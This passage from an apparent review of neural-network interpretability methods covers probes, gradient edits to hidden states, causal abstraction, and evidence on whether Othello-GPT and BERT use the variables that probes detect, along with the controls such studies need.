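In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small weight on this loss term reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering accuracy (the share of edits that gave the predicted output). Another version of the term applies only to the directions DAS has learned. When it replaced the usual loss entirely on artificial data with ten classes, the distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was 99.9%, compared with 99.7% under the usual loss. The learned directions also transferred better to classes with a different spacing. Over 30 runs, differences in the earth mover's distance accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy after transfer.

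The results are encouraging, but the transfer tests used only artificial data. The loss reduces all divergence, harmless or not. In a gradient edit, pulling the whole state towards an average could erase other details of the input, which would lower selectivity. The loss also requires natural states with the target value, so it can't help with unreachable Othello boards.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) steered a language model's prediction from one distribution to another. Moving the hidden state in a straight line between two average states produced predictions far from the intended family of distributions, while moving it along a curve fitted to natural states kept them much closer. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares the same two kinds of path, but its design favours the curve because the curved path changes only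 64 principal components and keeps the rest of the prompt's hidden state, whereas the straight path overwrites the whole state.

A generative model can learn this shape without anyone specifying a curve. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model on a language model's hidden states and uses it to keep steered states close to natural ones. Image diffusion models can make an unrealistic picture realistic while preserving its content. With hidden states, the correction might also restore the old value of the edited property, so researchers would need to rerun a validation probe afterwards.

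Researchers can replace a token's whole hidden state with one from another input. The new state is natural because the model produced it from a real input, though it may not fit the states of the surrounding tokens. The replacement changes the property under study and everything else that differs between the two inputs. Replacing only one component is more specific, but the edited state can leave the natural distribution, as the disc example shows. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) uses real inputs to set the size of an edit. To test whether a linear probe's direction for birth year affects Llama-2-7B, it moves the hidden state only as far along that direction as a real source state lies. If the model uses the direction, the decade it predicts should move towards the source's.

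Keeping edits natural also makes it impossible to separate properties that always occur together. In the first section's example, testing whether the later layers read coordinate a or coordinate b requires a state in which a and b differ, and the network never produces one. A penalty strong enough to rule out such states would make a and b change together, so the test could no longer distinguish them.

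## What a changed output shows about the probed variable

Suppose an edit makes a probe report a black disc on E6, and the network's moves change to suit the new board. To conclude that the network uses its record of E6, researchers need four premises:

1. The probe reads a variable that the network has encoded, and does not compute it itself.
2. The edit changed that variable and little else.
3. The later layers treat the edited state as they would treat a natural one.
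4. The output changed as the variable predicts, and by more than it does under control edits.

### Does the probe read the variable or compute it?

If a hidden state preserves the whole input, a powerful enough classifier can compute any property of the input from it. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) therefore measured how much a probe can learn by itself. The main test used part-of-speech tagging, which sorts words into 45 classes such as singular noun. For the *control task*, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A language model's training gives it no information about these tags, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag.

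The table gives accuracy in percent for probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same MLP with 40% dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on real tags and on random ones "selectivity", which is different from the selectivity of an edit. The large MLP gains almost nothing on the real tags but memorises far more random ones, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units improves selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy, but dropout doesn't improve it. Tucker and colleagues' dropout probes may therefore be better at using every copy of a property, but no less able to compute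 the property themselves.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel and colleagues argue for the opposite policy, which is to use the most accurate probe available. They treat probing as a way to estimate the mutual information between a property t and the hidden state h:

I(t; h) = H(t) − H(t | h) ≥ H(t) − loss

H(t) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the hidden state, and H(t | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected cross-entropy loss on new data can't be lower than H(t | h), so H(t) minus that loss is a lower bound on the information the state carries about the property. If H(t) is 3.0 nats, a probe with a loss of 0.5 shows that the state carries at least 2.5 nats, and a better probe with a loss of 0.3 raises the bound to 2.7. On this view, a simple probe merely underestimates the information in the state.

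Pimentel and colleagues also object to the design of control tasks. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same tag everywhere, so a probe does best purely by memorising each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a related problem. Its probe, which prompts the language model instead of training a classifier on top of it, scored 74.48% on random tags, 19.8 points below its score on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this was the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the same paper indicated the opposite. The random tags depend only on the word's identity, which hidden states usually encode, so high accuracy on the control task can come partly from the hidden state.

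Mutual information is the wrong quantity for gradient edits. The moves of an Othello game determine the board, so a hidden state that only stored the moves would carry full information about every tile. A useful measure would capture how hard it is for a probe to extract the variable from the hidden state. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers one such measure, the length of the message needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. The message is longer when the probe needs many examples or a complicated rule.

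Testing probes on an untrained network gives a cruder estimate of how much they compute themselves. When Othello-GPT had random weights, Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones, which suggests they could compute little of the board. But training might only have made the moves easier to extract, with the probes still computing the board from them. The labels "mine" and "yours" provide better evidence, because a linear probe using them reads the board almost perfectly and has very little left to compute.

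Those labels also imply that the first premise was not strictly true of Li and colleagues' probe, which probably computed "black" from two other variables. A successful edit is therefore evidence about the variables the probe uses to compute its answer, and the variable the researchers named may not be one of them.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues show that interventions have a similar problem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025). They study causal abstraction, which tests whether a network implements a given algorithm. Researchers run the algorithm on two inputs, copy an intermediate variable from the second run into the first, and record the new answer. They then do the equivalent in the network by copying coordinates under an invertible map, as in Kim's edits. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of cases in which the network then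 gives the algorithm's new answer.

DAS, the method described earlier, allows only rotations as maps. Sutter and colleagues prove that if any invertible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with every network that meets five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all finite texts is.
- At every layer, different inputs have different hidden states.
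- At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that produces it.
- The network is large enough to match the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption lets the map work like a lookup table, because each hidden state identifies its input. The third ensures that there is always a hidden state that gives the answer the algorithm requires. The map then only has to send each combination of inputs to a suitable state, whatever the network normally does.

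Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using invertible neural networks. One test used sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John, in which the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm's intermediate variable records the order in which the names recur. For a Pythia language model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map reached nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of the model's training. This included the untrained model, whose weights were random and which could not do the task, so it did not meet the fifth assumption. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained.

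The nonlinear map failed, however, when the test sentences contained names that were not in its training data. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, base their reply on this kind of failure. They accept the theorem and agree that the network implements all these algorithms in a minimal sense, since the maps give researchers control over its output. But they argue that an algorithm explains a network's behaviour only if it helps to predict what the network will do with new inputs or after more training. A map that works only for names in its training data does not meet this requirement. Neither they nor Sutter and colleagues give a general answer to how complex a map researchers should allow.

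The theorem doesn't apply directly to gradient edits, because Sutter and colleagues' maps are trained using the network's output and an ordinary probe isn't. Someone could train a very powerful probe to compute the board from an untrained Othello network's hidden state, then edit that state until the probe decoded a different disc. But this wouldn't make the untrained network predict legal moves.

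### Why a natural-looking edit can still mislead

Even linear maps can give false positives if they are trained on the output. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, tested a made-up rule of English in which "the man" takes a singular verb and "the woman" a plural one. They trained a map slightly more flexible than a rotation on the language model Pythia-1B. Copying one coordinate between sentences then changed the verb as if the model followed this rule.

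This can happen even in a state with just two coordinates. Let g be the subject's gender (−1 for "man", 1 for "woman") and let n control the verb, which is singular when n is negative. Both subjects are singular, so their states (g, n) are (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5). Copying the component along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 from "woman" to "man" adds (1, 1) to the state of "man" and gives (0, 0.5), so the verb becomes plural. The copied component raised n only because the subjects differ in gender, yet the model doesn't use gender to choose the verb.

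Using n would not help a probe trained to recognise gender, because n is the same for both subjects. An edit through that probe would change g and leave the verb singular, which is the correct result. An edit could also change n when the probed property and n are correlated in the probe's training data, as the subject's number and the preferred verb form are. The low selectivity of gradient edits in BERT's final layer shows that such side effects are a practical problem.

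Keeping edited states natural doesn't remove this problem. Pernicious divergence can make an edit misleading, but here n = 0.5 is an ordinary value for a plural subject. According to the 2026 paper, an edited state may be one the model often reaches, but not from these inputs. The later layers would then process the state normally, and the conclusion about gender would still be false.

Another check is to remove the supposed variable and see whether performance drops. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found two directions in Llama-3.1-8B that seemed to encode whether an addition such as 27 + 64 requires carrying a one. Changing the hidden state along them altered the answer by ten, as expected. But when the researchers removed both directions, the model still got 98.8% of the sums right, compared with 99.1% before and an average of 99.12% after removing random pairs of directions. The model apparently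 didn't need the two directions, unless other components made up for the loss.

Davies and Khakzar point out that if changing property A and changing property B have the same effect on behaviour, the effect can't show which property explains the behaviour. To tell them apart, researchers have to find inputs for which A and B predict different outputs.

### How much the output has to get right

The Othello test separates explanations well because it provides a detailed prediction for every case. If the edited board has 30 empty tiles and 8 legal moves, a random choice of 8 of those tiles would match the legal moves about once in 5.9 million attempts.

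The task is easier than that figure suggests, because most legal moves stay the same when one disc flips. Without an edit, Li and colleagues' lists had an average of 1.34 wrong tiles (2.68 errors, at two per wrong tile). If one of the eight tiles is wrong, there are 8 × 22 = 176 ways to replace one tile with another, and only one of them corrects the list. A change from "was" to "were" is a choice between two options, so a large enough random disturbance will often produce the expected word. The edits to BERT towards opposite parses make random disturbance a less likely explanation, but they still test only one contrast.

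The legal moves also play no part in making the Othello edit, because the gradient comes only from the probe's loss. The one small exception is that Li and colleagues report results for the starting layer that gave the fewest errors, but choosing among at most eight layers could hardly turn useless edits into almost perfect ones.

The only baseline was leaving the state alone. Ideally, the baselines would also have included other edits of the same size, but the test cases partly serve as controls for each other, because flipping E6 and flipping C4 usually require different changes to the list of moves.

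### The argument applied to three cases

The Othello experiment supports the fourth premise most strongly. It supports the second and third only indirectly, but side effects alone could hardly produce the complete list of legal moves so often. The experiment is therefore evidence that information about who owns each disc, somewhere in layers 4 to 8, affects which moves the network treats as legal.

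A positive result is convincing only if the edit was selective, while a null result requires the edit to have changed every copy of the information. The 2021 null result in question-answering BERT therefore supported only the narrow claim that BERT's answers didn't depend on the information the probe had used. BERT might still have relied on a redundant encoding of syntax that the edit left in place.

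Such a null result should change one's mind only a little, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a researcher thinks a network is equally likely to use syntax or not. If it does, an ordinary probe misses the relevant copy 60% of the time, and the edit then has no effect. If it doesn't, the edit never has an effect. After a null result, the probability that the network uses syntax is 0.5 × 0.6/(0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 37.5%. With a better probe that misses the copy only 10% of the time, the probability would be 9%. The later null result on the HANS sentences, which persisted at every dropout rate, therefore deserves more weight than the one from 2021.

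For number agreement, the location of the edit matters. An edit to BERT's final layer shows control over the verb but is weak evidence of how BERT selected it. Giulianelli and colleagues' edits to an LSTM are better evidence because they came well before the verb.

Parasite Features adds evidence from a transformer. Sutter, Yao and colleagues compared their invented gender rule with ordinary number agreement, again in Pythia-1B and at the subject's last token. They moved hidden states to many points in the learned two-dimensional space and recorded which verb form the model favoured at each point. For number agreement, unedited sentences with plural subjects already lay in the region where the model favoured plural verbs, and those with singular subjects lay in the singular region. For the invented rule, "man" and "woman" sentences lay side by side in the singular region, separated along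 one diagonal, while the verb changed along the other. This contrast supports the claim that the model uses the subject's number to choose the verb. Researchers could also use the method to study probes, by mapping the output around a state before and after a gradient edit.

### Using a board and having a world model

Li and colleagues presented their results as evidence of a world model, which goes further than claiming that the network uses a variable. Geiger, Harding and Icard give three conditions for an internal state to represent a property: the state carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the state can misrepresent the property. Othello-GPT meets all three. Probes find the information, and edits show that the network uses it. An edited state misrepresents the true board, and the network then makes the expected mistakes, such as predicting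 a move that is legal only on the edited board.

But representing the 64 tiles may not amount to having a model of the game. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, define a world model as a representation or mapping of a world that ideally preserves its structure. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and looked for a linear map from one model's hidden states to another's. After mapping, the average cosine similarity was between 69% and 97%, depending on the models and data. They consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probing studies provided.

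That seems too generous, because the compared models can hardly have shared an accurate model of the board and its rules. Each had seen only 20,000 games, and after training on that many synthetic games, their top prediction was illegal 27% to 38% of the time. All the models received the same moves, so their hidden states might be similar for simpler reasons, such as encoding the latest move or the stage of the game. Comparing trained models with untrained ones would help test this, but the published similarities cover only trained pairs. The study also made no edits to the hidden states, so it doesn't show whether the models use what they have in common.

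Another of its results is evidence against the models having learned a complete representation of the game. After training on the full synthetic dataset, the models chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When Yuan and Søgaard asked for two moves in a row, the error rate was between 2.8% and 6.2%. A player who knew the board and the rules would find the second move about as easy as the first.

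*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* describes in more detail how the network gets from the board to the moves. For each MLP neuron, the researchers trained a small decision tree to predict its activity from the contents of the tiles, the latest move and the discs that move flipped. Each tree made at most four successive checks, yet the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. Some of these neurons detect when a particular diagonal line makes a particular move legal.

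To test this causally, the researchers switched off the neurons for one such pattern. They compared positions where only that pattern made the move legal with positions where only a different pattern did. Over the 48 tiles outside the centre, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of the first group and 7.9% of the second. So the neurons help the network predict moves made legal by the pattern they appear to detect. But even in the first group, most moves kept more than a tenth of their probability, and the paper concludes that the network has other mechanisms too.

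These findings support the claim that the network uses the board state, without relying on gradient edits. They also suggest that the network encodes the rules partly as many local patterns, each for a certain tile and direction. Li and colleagues' edits can't distinguish such a collection from a single general rule, because both predict the same legal moves. Whether the collection counts as a world model depends on how the term is defined.

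The experiments also measured only how the edits affected the next move. If the network had a model of how the game unfolds, flipping a disc through an edit should affect which discs later moves turn over. That would be hard to show in Othello-GPT, because it recomputes the board from the full move list at every step and could easily recover the disc's original color.

### Controls for a convincing study

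Random edits of the same length are the simplest control, but a weak one. In a space of 512 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√512 = 0.044 with any given direction, so a random edit of length 10 moves the state only about 0.44 along a direction that matters. A stricter control is an edit of the same length towards a different target, such as another tile. Davies and colleagues used random changes to choose the size limit for their gradient edits to BERT. Hanna and Mueller changed random features as a control, and Parasite Features used random directions, but neither study edited through a nonlinear probe.

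Editing through a probe trained on meaningless labels tests whether the method itself changes the output. A version of Hewitt and Liang's control task would work better than shuffling the labels, which leaves the probe nothing to learn that applies to new states. Researchers could give each of the 60 playable tiles a random colour and train a probe to report the colour of the tile just played. The probe would be accurate and the edits would reach their target, but the colours have no connection with the rules. Any change in the predicted moves would then show how much such edits disturb the network in general. According to the 2025 paper by Sutter, Minder and colleagues, Arora and colleagues applied control tasks to learned interventions in 2024. No study of gradient edits through nonlinear probes appears to have used them.

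A judge probe should differ in design from the probe that guides the edit, or both may miss the same errors. Canby and colleagues used both MLPs and linear probes as judges, and the choice affected how well linear edits compared with gradient edits. Khorasani and colleagues also used separate validation probes. Li and colleagues checked edited states with the next layer's probe, which had the same design as the probe that guided the edit. A linear probe for "mine" and "yours" would be a better judge of their edits, and a second linear probe for whose turn it is would show which of the two variables had changed.

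Interchange interventions are a useful comparison for gradient edits because they use hidden states that the network really produces. For number agreement, researchers can replace the hidden state of "key" with that of "keys" from an otherwise identical sentence, and separately make a gradient edit to the original state of "key" with the target value "plural". If the gradient edit changes the verb much more than the replacement does, it has probably pushed the state too far or changed something besides number.

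In Othello, two real games rarely differ in just one disc, so replacing the whole hidden state would change too much. Researchers could instead use the partial swap that *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes for DAS, and exchange only the components along the tile's "mine", "yours" and "empty" directions. These directions come from a probe, so they don't depend on the output. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared learned directions with whole-state replacements, and Chen and Chin used hidden states from real sentences. No published work appears to compare interchange interventions with gradient edits through a nonlinear probe on the same inputs.
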